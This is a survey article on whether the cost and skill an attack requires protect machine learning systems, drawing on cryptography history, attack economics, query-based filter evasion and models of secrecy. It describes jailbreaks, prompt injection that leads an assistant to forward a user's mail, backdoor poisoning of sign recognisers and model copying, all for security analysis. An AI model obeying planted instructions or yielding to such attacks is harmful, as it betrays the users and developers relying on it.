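# Attacker cost and expertise as a defence for machine learning systems

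## The argument that attacks are too difficult

The difficulty argument is the claim that a machine learning system is adequately protected because attacking it takes skill, knowledge, time or money that likely attackers lack. Machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, filter mail, recognise faces and road signs, flag malicious software and, as large language models, answer questions and operate other programs. Researchers know how to mislead most kinds, so whoever runs one has to decide which weaknesses to repair and which to accept. A common reason for accepting a weakness is that few people could exploit it.

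It is reasonable to argue from cost. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, follows the computer scientist Butler Lampson in observing that no real system is perfectly secure. Burglars can get into most houses, and owners buy locks only until more protection would cost more than recovering from a burglary. The argument becomes a problem when people call an attack difficult without saying what makes it difficult, for whom, and for how long.

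### Five kinds of attack

The oldest kind of attack alters the input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a filter and leave the message readable. Images can be altered in the same way. In one of the ​survey's experiments, small changes to the pixels of a photograph made a humanoid robot's vision system, trained to recognise 28 objects, mistake a laundry detergent for a cup.

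Poisoning happens earlier, in the data the system learns from. Someone who slips mislabelled pictures into the training set of a road-sign recogniser can train it to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carries a particular mark. The recogniser still classifies unmarked signs correctly, so ordinary testing will not reveal the fault.

To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute on the pairs. The attacker may want the copy simply to avoid paying for the original. They may also use it to prepare a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute and then used on the real system. Papernot notes that such attacks often work on the real system because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes.

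Language models introduced two more kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to pick a lock, but give the steps when the user asks for them as a scene in a novel. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many forbidden requests. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the victim is usually the model's own user. For example, an assistant asked to summarise the page might follow the attacker's instructions and forward the user's mail.

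### Threat models

How hard an attack is depends on who is attacking. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources.

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (what the system measures in each input), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, and testers use this case to find out how much damage an attack could do. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows a good deal. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it learned from animal pictures and that its inputs are pixels, and can collect similar pictures and train a substitute. Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can alter the training data and others only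 the inputs, and the task may limit their changes further. Malicious software, for example, must still work after its author has disguised it.

The usual threat models leave out the attacker's money, skill and patience, so the difficulty argument does address a gap in them. Papernot observes that early research on evading classifiers counted the attacker's costs and that most later work stopped doing so, probably because the field turned to images, which anyone can alter immediately and however they like. An intruder who must keep adapting to a network monitor may face much higher costs for each attack. Researchers have since tried to quantify such costs with formal models.

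### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. The attack needs a resource R, which may be skill, inside knowledge, time, money or access.
2. The attackers who matter lack R.
3. They cannot buy, borrow or automate R cheaply.
4. All of this stays true while the system is in use.

The operator concludes from these premises that the remaining risk is acceptable. That conclusion also requires a judgement about damage, since even an unlikely attack may be intolerable if it would be ruinous. The premises are different kinds of claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

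Whether an attack needs R depends on the easiest route to the goal. One successful attack without R refutes the claim that R is needed, while a failed attack shows only that one method failed. Biggio and Roli describe an example. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to get malicious files past it. Against one nonlinear version, their most aggressive attack worked for 0.025 per cent of the files, or one in four thousand. They had no proof of robustness but suspected, wrongly, that the detector's internal transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli, with colleagues, then looked for an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers and found that it could simply follow the gradient, the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable. The one-in-four-thousand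 figure had mostly reflected the weakness of the first attack, which is why researchers now ask for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

Evidence of what attackers have and lack comes from sources such as incident reports, captured tools and discussions on criminal forums. An absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that attackers lack the means, because capable people may not have tried yet, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing. The argument also depends heavily on which attackers matter. An operator may be right that vandals lack the skill but wrong to say the same of a foreign intelligence service.

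To claim that attackers cannot get a resource is to claim that it would cost them too much, and it may be cheap. Papernot remarks that there is little sense in making CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, hard for machine learning models when people will solve large numbers of them for low pay. Automation similarly reduces the skill an attacker needs. Biggio and Roli cite phishing kits, which break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there without the user having to know how. USENIX's *Cost of Attack*, a conference slide on attackers' resources, makes the general point that a surplus of one resource lowers the need for the others. Its example is an outside auditor who attacked a client's network as a test. He worked out which telephone numbers led to modems, got from there into the local network, and with more work learned passwords, until an alarm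 ended the exercise. Because he could gain inside knowledge by putting in time, a list of what he lacked at the outset would have predicted very little about how far he got.

The last premise is a forecast, and it needs to distinguish the effort of finding a working attack for the first time from the effort of reusing one. Suppose a specialist spends three weeks developing a universal jailbreak and then posts it. The next user can copy it in a minute. That minute is now the relevant figure, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability, and a developer who still quotes three weeks is describing only the effort of discovery. Relevant evidence includes how attacks spread, how long they keep working after the defender learns of them, and whether the price of the necessary skill is falling.

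### Five things that "difficult" can mean

The resource R covers several sorts of obstacle, and they give way to different things.

| Obstacle | What the attacker faces | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret design | Ignorance of how the system or its defences work | A leak, reverse engineering, or inference from the system's answers |
| Secret key | Lack of one small secret, although the design is public | Theft or guessing of the key, until the owner changes it |
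| Scarce skill | Few people can devise or carry out the attack | Training, hiring, published methods, ready-made tools |
| High running cost | Every attack uses up time, computing or money | Cheaper resources, or a larger prize |
| Risk of being caught | Exposure, loss of access, punishment | Anonymity, a safe jurisdiction, or indifference |

Reliance on the first of these as a main protection goes by the name of security through obscurity.

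Suppose a mail provider hides the rules of its spam filter and tells customers that spammers will find the filter too hard to beat. The hidden rules are a secret design. They are not a key, even though the provider can adjust them every week, because a sound key remains secure under heavy use, while each verdict of the filter reveals a little about the rules. A spammer can open an account with the provider, send himself variants of a message and see which arrive.

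Evading a spam filter can take little skill and no knowledge of its rules. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers routinely misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of honest mail, which they guessed at random from a vocabulary. Inventing a new trick takes more skill, but it only has to be invented once. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside attached pictures, where the text filters of the time could not read it, and they sent huge numbers of these pictures through 2006 and 2007.

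Running cost could be a better obstacle here, since spam is profitable only in bulk. Before 2010, researchers had proposed training filters to spread their weight evenly over many words, so that a spammer would have to change more of each message to get it through. Any protection this gives also applies against a spammer who has read the filter's code. The risk of being caught depends on whether the provider traces and closes abusive accounts. If the rules leaked, the provider would lose the secrecy of its design but keep whatever protection the other obstacles gave. Customers can't tell from the provider's statement how much protection that is.

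### Kerckhoffs, Shannon, and Saltzer and Schroeder

Military cryptographers had this argument long before machine learning existed. In *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, the Dutch linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. Its codebooks, tables and machines, as distinct from its key, should not need to be secret, and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The key should be easy to remember without notes and easy to change. The other three requirements concern use by telegraph, portability and ease of use. Kerckhoffs reasoned that even if every clerk is loyal, equipment that many officers carry is at risk in every engagement.

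The second requirement became Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) argues more broadly that any secret is a point where a system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

Kerckhoffs rejected the difficulty argument when his opponents made it about military ciphers. They said that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and an army can always change the key. He admitted that this sounded reasonable but called it false. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. Also, once the enemy has solved one message, he can immediately read every later message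 in the same key, so he needs the three or four hours only once per key, not for every message as the opponents had assumed. Kerckhoffs agreed that a cipher must allow key changes but did not trust an army to manage them through a long campaign.

He was scathing about the sources of difficulty estimates. Professors were recommending ciphers for war that he thought a moderately experienced codebreaker would solve in under an hour, and he blamed their confidence partly on the neglect of codebreaking as a study. His best evidence is an anecdote about a French minister of war who could not find the key to a dispatch from an attaché. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try without the key, and the son had the text within a few hours.

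In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon made it a standing assumption that the enemy knows the system, which is now known as Shannon's maxim. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because one has to expect the enemy to find the system out. He also reasoned that a secret design acts as a very small key. A codebreaker who does not know which of three ciphers is in use can treat the choice as part of the key. This multiplies the possibilities by three, while one extra random letter in the key would multiply them by twenty-six.

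Shannon measured the practical security of a cipher by the effort needed to break it. He defined a cipher's work characteristic, W(N), as the average labour, in man-hours for example, needed to find the key from N intercepted letters. A good practical cipher keeps W(N) high for as many letters as the sender expects to transmit under one key, or at least delays the solution until the information is stale. But the designer has to maximise the *minimum* work over every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of, and Shannon observed that new methods had broken many ciphers built to resist all known ones.

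His own numbers show how far apart two honest estimates can be. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A machine that tried a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try them all. If the codebreaker can test part of the key at a time, and each test rules out half of the remaining keys, about 88 tests are enough. Substitution ciphers are open to this sort of attack because letter frequencies let the codebreaker check a guess about a single letter.

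Saltzer and Schroeder brought both lines of thought to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design holds that a protection mechanism should depend on possession of keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page on which they explain open design.

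Saltzer and Schroeder's principles also include work factor, the cost of defeating a mechanism compared with the resources of the expected attacker. This is compatible with their principle that a mechanism must not rely on attackers' ignorance of its design. An evaluator may accept a mechanism because it costs too much to defeat, provided that the cost is estimated for an attacker who has already read the design. In a footnote, they record a dissent common among people used to military security, who accept the principle about ignorance but would hide the design anyway, because hiding it may raise the cost of penetration and especially the risk of detection. On this view, secrecy can supplement a mechanism that works without it. Whether secrecy helps in practice is a separate dispute, with its own models and tests.

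Papernot expects secrecy to do little to protect machine learning systems. An insider may leak a secret model, the owner of a device that contains one may extract it, and anyone who can query it may train a substitute. Kerckhoffs's principle is also hard to apply to machine learning. It requires the secret part of a system to be small and easy to change, like a cipher's key, and a trained model often has no obvious equivalent. Much of what an attacker would want to know lies in the model's parameters, which can number in the billions, and replacing them means retraining the model.

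## Economic models of what an attack costs

An attack that is expensive to develop can still be worthwhile if the attacker can use it often enough. An attacker who wants money can calculate how many uses it would take to recover the development cost.

### The break-even point

Let F be the cost of finding a working attack, or discovery cost, and c the cost of each use, or reuse cost. If a use succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth g to the attacker, he makes pg − c on an average use. After N uses he has made a profit if

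N(pg − c) > F.

In a hypothetical example, finding an attack costs $50,000, each use costs $1, half of all uses succeed, and each success brings in $5. The attacker makes an average of $1.50 per use and breaks even after about 33,333 uses. If the attacker could buy the same attack, or have software find it, for $330, he would break even after 220 uses, even though the target system is the same.

Security mechanisms can raise an attacker's costs by making him spend more resources or by making failure worse for him, for instance because he gets caught, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, point out. To include the risk of getting caught, let q be the probability that it happens on any one use and L what it would cost him. The condition becomes N(pg − c − qL) > F, where qL is the expected penalty per use. With the same invented numbers:

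| Expected penalty per use | Uses to break even, F = $50,000 | Uses to break even, F = $330 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,333 | 220 |
| $1.00 | 100,000 | 660 |
| $1.50 or more | Never | Never |

Raising the cost of discovering an attack only delays the attacker's profit, but a high enough cost or penalty per use prevents any profit, however many times the attacker tries.

The success rate matters most when margins are thin. If p falls to 0.25 in the example without a penalty, an average use makes 25 cents instead of $1.50, and the $50,000 attack needs 200,000 uses to break even. If a success were worth $500, the same fall in p would only raise the break-even point from about 201 uses to about 403. Some scores for defences leave out the attacker's gain. *TRACE* (2026), on testing language models in multi-turn conversations, divides the attacker's average effort per test case by the share of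 cases in which the attack succeeds. A defence's score is the factor by which it increases this effort per success. A defence that halved the success rate and left the effort per case unchanged would score 2.0 whether a success was worth $5 or $500.

The developer can also limit N by fixing the weakness. If that happens after 10,000 uses, the attacker in the example has lost $35,000 on the expensive version of the attack and made $14,670 on the cheap one. The number of potential victims limits N too. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use nearly the same formula for attacks on ordinary software. They note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers who want money therefore concentrate on popular programs, even though these are the best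 protected.

F is hard to estimate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates it for language models as the dollar cost to a budget-conscious attacker of finding one reusable universal jailbreak. But an attacker may have to pay for much more than the search. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, on the economics of cybercrime. In his view, the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks without recognisable marks, not the optimisation that produces a misleading input.

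### The cheapest input that gets through

A disguise has a cost of its own, because a spam message full of innocent words sells less. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, start from the message the spammer would ideally send, and define an adversarial cost function, a(x), as the loss from sending some other message x instead. In the linear version,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ*|,

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message, xᵢ* its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would probably cost more than removing most other words. The attacker wants the cheapest message that the filter accepts.

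The attacker does not know the filter's weights, but he has one message that it blocks and one that it accepts, and he can submit others and see the verdicts. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters learnable if some method always finds a lowest-cost accepted message with polynomially many queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, measured by the number of features and the length of a full description of the filter and the two starting messages. The class is k-learnable if the method finds an accepted message whose cost is within a factor k of the lowest. Neither definition requires the attacker to reconstruct the whole filter.

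Some filters are not learnable. Suppose a filter accepts only two of all possible messages, and the attacker starts with the more costly one. The attacker can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of features. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations. Such a filter would be impractical for a mail service, however. Many real spam filters at the time were linear classifiers, which give each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features present in a message, and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

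If the features of a linear classifier can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close to the lowest evasion cost as he likes. He changes a blocked input into an accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed affects the verdict, so he adjusts it to find an input at the threshold. From there he varies each remaining feature to see how far it must move to flip the verdict, which reveals its relative weight. The lowest-cost way to get the blocked input accepted is then to change only the feature that moves the score furthest for its cost.

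With yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, the task looks much harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But the attacker doesn't need to know which features matter. He starts from the accepted message, undoes every difference from his ideal message that he can undo without getting blocked, and replaces two differences with one wherever he can. If every change costs the same, the result costs at most twice the minimum.

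Lowd and Meek tried the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. The simulated spammer could add or obscure words from a list, and each query stood for a message sent to a test account. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise needed 23 changes to beat a naive Bayes filter, which weighs each word separately, and took 261,000 queries to find. With only the 1,000 most common words, it needed 34 changes and 25,000 queries. A maximum entropy filter was easier to beat, needing 12 changes and 10,000 queries with the short list. No disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the runs in which the search failed to start, which made up 16.3 per cent of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually avoid this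 problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

The queries add to the discovery cost, while the changed words reduce the gain from every message sent, so a spammer with a short list saves on F but gives up some of g. The number of queries can also vary widely and still be polynomial. At one message a second, 10,000 queries take under three hours and 261,000 take three days, and the worst run needed nearly 6.5 million. A provider that limited or watched test accounts could make the larger numbers impractical. But Lowd and Meek designed their methods to be easy to analyse, and expected that a spammer who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers and some simple logical rules, so they don't show how many queries it would take to evade a neural network.

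### When the defender responds

Lowd and Meek assumed that the filter does not change while the attacker probes it, and they left open whether what he learns would help him against a retrained filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had modelled the contest as a game in which both sides have costs and make moves. For the defender, measuring each feature of a message may have a cost, and so does blocking legitimate mail or letting spam through. For the spammer, every change to a message has a cost. He finds the lowest-cost set of changes that will get his message accepted, and makes them only if they cost less than he would gain.

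The defender can then design a filter that anticipates a spammer who reasons this way. For each message that looks legitimate, the improved filter identifies which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into it and adds up their probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message that got through and lost 1 for each added word. In the setting with the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the undisguised spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the improved filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

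These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer is rational and does not realise the filter has changed. A defence designed around an attacker's costs can fail against someone who ignores them. The paper's equations imply that if a spammer could have disguised a message at low cost but sends it as it is, the improved filter will accept it, because a rational spammer would never have sent it undisguised.

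Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds, and the version in which the spammer adds words never settled. Words typical of honest mail helped the spammer until he had used them so much that the filter associated them with spam. He then dropped them until the filter stopped associating them with spam, and went back to them. The defender's results alternated between two levels, though the improved filter did better than the ordinary one in every round. They proved that a stable outcome exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the general case open. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton later examined the question of equilibrium in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*.

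More defence can give attackers a reason to invest more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI, with the attacker paying a fixed cost to adopt it. The attacker's AI strengthens his attacks and erodes the defender's AI, so he gains more from each further unit of investment when there is more defence to erode. An estimate of attack cost made before the defender spends anything may therefore poorly predict how much attackers will be willing to spend afterwards.

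### A market price for a break

All these models need cost figures, and Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed getting them from a market. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it, so the figure reflects the most efficient attacker, who may be far better than the average one.

Rewards can put bounds on this cost. If a company pays $5,000 for the first working exploit in a competitor's product, the cost to break that product is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same sum. For its own product, the company can offer a reward for every new vulnerability and repair each one until the reports stop. Schechter reasons that anyone able to find another for less than the reward would have done so, and that the cost to break is therefore at least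 the reward. His precedent is RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system. To avoid overpaying, a company can start with a low reward and raise it over time. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treated this scheme as an auction and used auction theory to improve it.

The upper bound is fairly solid because somebody has sold an exploit at that price. The lower bound is less certain because it is inferred from nobody having sold at the lower price, and the best attackers may not have heard of the offer or may have a buyer who pays more. Schechter's procedure also requires the company to tell vulnerabilities apart and repair them one by one, which is difficult with language models. *AI Security Leaderboard* compares a model that has ten jailbreaks based on minor variations of one technique with a model that has ten distinct jailbreaks, and treats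 the second as more exposed and cheaper to break. A programme that paid for every successful prompt would count ten vulnerabilities in each model. A developer who has blocked one wording of a jailbreak also can't assume that the technique no longer works.

Even an accurate cost to break would not be enough to determine whether an attack is profitable. Schechter suggests that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. In a footnote, he adds the condition that the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The cost to break is essentially the fixed cost F, and without an estimate of N, the number of thefts that share it, it may give a false sense of safety.

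### Attacks that do not scale

Most internet users neglect most security precautions, and most of them escape regular harm. This would be very hard to explain if every user faced a determined attacker who tried everything, but Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that there are too few attackers for that. Two billion users would outnumber even two million attackers by a thousand to one. Attackers therefore have to choose whom to attack, and those who want money must expect to gain more than their costs, which include finding victims and turning access into cash.

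Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to its cost. Spam and computer viruses are scalable, but attacks that take effort for each victim are not. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a user's password from their dog's name. This may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

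An attacker who has to work on each victim could still make money if he knew whom to pick. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that such an attacker reaches so few people that he needs victims of well above average value and must be able to identify them. The later paper quantifies how hard it is to identify them. Suppose a fraction d of the population is worth attacking, and the attacker needs a fraction T of his attacks to pay off. The signs he uses to choose victims must then be about T/d times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and he needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the factor is 500. On the figures Herley cites, mammograms flag women who have cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't, even after decades of refinement. The attacker can meet his target by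 attacking only the few people who stand out most, but he then misses most of the worthwhile victims, however vulnerable they are.

An attacker who breaks in still has to make money from it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a password thief needs people who will accept the money and forward it by some irreversible route, and each can be used for only one or two transfers. One network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. Biggio and Roli, however, describe a flourishing underground economy that makes it easy to turn attacks into money, and extortion has since become far more lucrative than Herley's examples. According to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), average ransom payments had passed $2 million by 2025. But the gangs earned these sums by targeting high-profile victims rather than large numbers of them, which fits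 Herley's account quite well.

Herley concludes that defenders can give low priority to attacks that take effort for each victim, especially where worthwhile victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to profit from. He makes the difficulty argument carefully, specifying the attacker and explaining what stops him. The argument applies to populations, so a bank or a celebrity who is visibly worth the effort can't rely on it.

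### One attack for every copy

One of Herley's examples of a good defence is address space layout randomisation, which arranges each computer's memory differently, so that an exploit fitted to one machine will usually fail on the next. The attacker therefore has to do more work for each victim. Machine learning models usually lack this variation. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so an input that misleads one will generally mislead the rest. If the attack also transfers to other models, the attacker can spread the cost of discovering it over those as well.

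Herley's argument largely doesn't apply to jailbreaks. An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to search for worthwhile victims, because the target is the model itself, which the attacker can reach like any other user. An attacker who only wants the forbidden answer may not need to turn access into money either. The argument applies more to prompt injection. One web page with hidden instructions can reach every assistant that reads it, but most of the affected users may have nothing that the attacker can easily sell.

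Language models may also make it cheap to tailor attacks to individual victims. Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between tailored attacks on a few rich targets and generic attacks on many poor ones, because tailoring took human labour that language models can now do. In one of their tests, a language model searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool found. The search cost roughly $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the conventional tool, but Carlini and colleagues expect such prices to keep falling. *Ransomware 3.0* puts one run of its automated extortion prototype at about $0.70. At costs like these, a criminal could profit from victims who would have been unprofitable for Herley's attacker.

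### Attackers who do not want money

Both Herley and Carlini et al. model only attackers who want money. Carlini et al. list other motives, including curiosity, which was behind the Morris worm (an early self-spreading program), and politics, which was behind the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website. Other attackers aim to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or disable another country's infrastructure.

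For these attackers g has no market price, and a single success may be enough. The expected cost of one success is F + c/p, which in the invented example is $50,002, or $332 with the cheap version of the attack. Whether that deters an attacker depends on his budget and how badly he wants the result, so Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor is a better guide here than a break-even point. Few hobbyists would spend $50,000, but an attack that mainly takes time may not deter a hobbyist who enjoys the work. An estimate that values his evenings at a consultant's hourly rate will then overstate what the attack costs him.

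The harm to the victim can also be much larger than the attacker's gain. Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his bank account. Herley replies that anyone trying to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed. He may well be right, but the attackers were not trying to make money, and Honan still lost his data.

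## Models and tests of whether secrecy helps the defender

Hiding a system's design makes it harder for attackers to find a working attack, but also harder for other people to find flaws and report them to the developer. Security specialists have opposed relying on secrecy for decades, mostly based on experience, because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, offer what they describe as the first rigorous model of the question, and their results favour openness. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked image classifiers and concluded that concealment can help the defender.

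### Who searches a closed system

Park and Park model people who choose whether to search a system for flaws. Honest searchers report what they find, and malicious ones exploit it or sell it. Whoever finds a flaw first "wins" the system. If several people search the same system, searcher i wins with probability

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / Σⱼ w(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is his skill, w is a weight that increases with skill, and the sum covers everyone searching that system. Someone with weight 3 who competes with three people of weight 1 therefore wins half the time. Honest and malicious searchers have the same distribution of skill, so any difference in the results comes from their motives.

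Searching an open system costs nothing, and searching a closed one costs k. Park and Park define openness to include documentation, payments for reported flaws and promises not to sue researchers, so k covers legal risk as well as effort. They assume that malicious searchers usually gain more from finding a flaw, since a serious one can sell for a lot of money, while honest searchers get a modest reward or some professional credit. One hacker they quote had become more likely to report flaws, but would have taken every dollar ten or fifteen years earlier.

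In an invented case, two equally skilled people consider searching a closed system, and each would win with probability 0.5 if both searched. The search costs 20. A find is worth 100 to the malicious searcher and 10 to the honest one, so they expect:

- malicious: 0.5 × 100 − 20 = +30
- honest: 0.5 × 10 − 20 = −15

In this example, closing the system makes it more profitable to attack. The honest searcher stays out of a closed system because, even if he were certain to win, the search would cost more than the find is worth to him. With no competitor, the malicious searcher can expect 100 − 20 = 80. If the system were open, both would search it, the honest searcher would get there first half the time, and the malicious one would expect only 50.

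In the simplest version of Park and Park's model, two searchers choose between an open and a closed system, and each can search only one. Park and Park prove that if a find is worth at least twice the search cost k to a malicious searcher, whoever wins the closed system is more likely to be malicious than whoever wins the open one. Secrecy can work when k is more than half the find's value. If k were 60 in the invented case, the malicious searcher would expect 40 from searching the closed system alone and 50 from competing in the open one, so he would choose the open one. This protects the closed system only because he can't search both. If he had time to, he would search the closed one as well for the extra 40.

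Park and Park then extend the model to many searchers and many systems, with rewards that vary from person to person. With enough searchers, malicious ones are more likely to win any given closed system than any given open one, even counting the cases in which nobody finds anything.

### What the result depends on

The proof works only if some honest searchers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park consider this realistic because people often find flaws by accident. If searching had even a small cost for everyone, competition would eventually drive away all but the most motivated people from both open and closed systems as the number of searchers grew, and the mix of honest and malicious searchers could become the same in both. Park and Park expect openness to keep its advantage at realistic numbers of searchers, but they haven't proved it.

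There must also be enough searchers, because a closed system may escape attention altogether if there are only a few. Park and Park calculated how many would be enough if one in five were malicious, and got 6 to 4,303, depending on the other assumptions. Six are enough when a find is worth twice as much to the average malicious searcher as to the average honest one, skill makes little difference and the closed system takes little effort to search. The number rises to 4,303 when the two groups have nearly the same motives, skill matters a lot and searching takes a lot of effort. These are cautious upper bounds, and the true numbers are probably lower. A popular chatbot presumably attracts enough searchers under almost any of these assumptions, but a fraud detector that one bank uses internally may not.

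The last assumption is that developers repair reported flaws. Park and Park judge a system's security by who finds its flaws first, and leave what happens afterwards out of the model. This simplification is often reasonable for ordinary software but much more doubtful for machine learning. A known weakness may have no repair, as with a jailbreak technique that still works in other wordings each time the developer blocks one. If the developer has released the model's weights (its trained parameters), he can publish a better version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

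Some invented numbers show how much the repair rate matters. Suppose that malicious searchers are the first to find a flaw in 20 of 100 open systems, and honest searchers are first in the other 80. Of 100 closed systems, malicious searchers are first in 50, honest ones are first in 40, and nobody finds a flaw in the remaining 10. If every report leads to a repair, 20 open systems and 50 closed ones are exposed. If no report leads to a repair, and attackers eventually learn of every reported flaw, all 100 open systems and 90 closed ones are exposed. Fewer open systems than closed ones are exposed as long as developers repair more than a quarter of the reported flaws.

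AI tools now find software flaws faster than developers can check and fix them. Park and Park argue that this shortage of repairs would strengthen their result, because honest searchers get less satisfaction from reporting a flaw that nobody fixes, and so have even less reason to make the effort of searching a closed system. This is a plausible account of who searches, but their measure of security doesn't capture that an honest find is also worth less to the defender when no repair follows.

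Disclosing a flaw can be useful even when nobody can repair it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) gives the example of anonymised data. Companies and public bodies released records with the names removed, including Netflix viewing histories and census data, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers showed that those people could be identified, and no anonymisation technique has since proved perfect. Nobody could take back the published data, but organisations now seem less willing to publish such datasets, and researchers developed differential privacy, which lets them reason mathematically about some of the risks of identification. If model weights follow the same pattern, disclosing a flaw will do little for models already released and may help people attack them, but it can prevent developers from releasing more models with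 the same flaw.

### Concealing whether a model is defended

Fenaux and colleagues studied the effect of keeping a much smaller secret, whether the defender's image classifier is an ordinary model or a "defended" one, built to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. The attacker uses a transfer attack and must decide whether to develop it on a defended or an undefended substitute.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine published attacks on 181 models, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. The models classified images from two standard collections: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes). The table shows the targets' average error rate across the nine attacks. For each collection, the defended substitute is the model of middling robustness among the defended models.

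| Target | No attack | Attack built on undefended substitute | Attack built on defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

On average, the attacker does better when his substitute model matches the target in whether it is defended. Defensive training probably removes many of the mistakes that ordinary models share, so an attack that exploits them achieves little against a defended model, but defended models still share other mistakes. When Fenaux and colleagues tried substitutes of widely varying robustness against defended CIFAR-10 models, the more robust ones were not consistently better. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target has a defence, even if he doesn't know which one.

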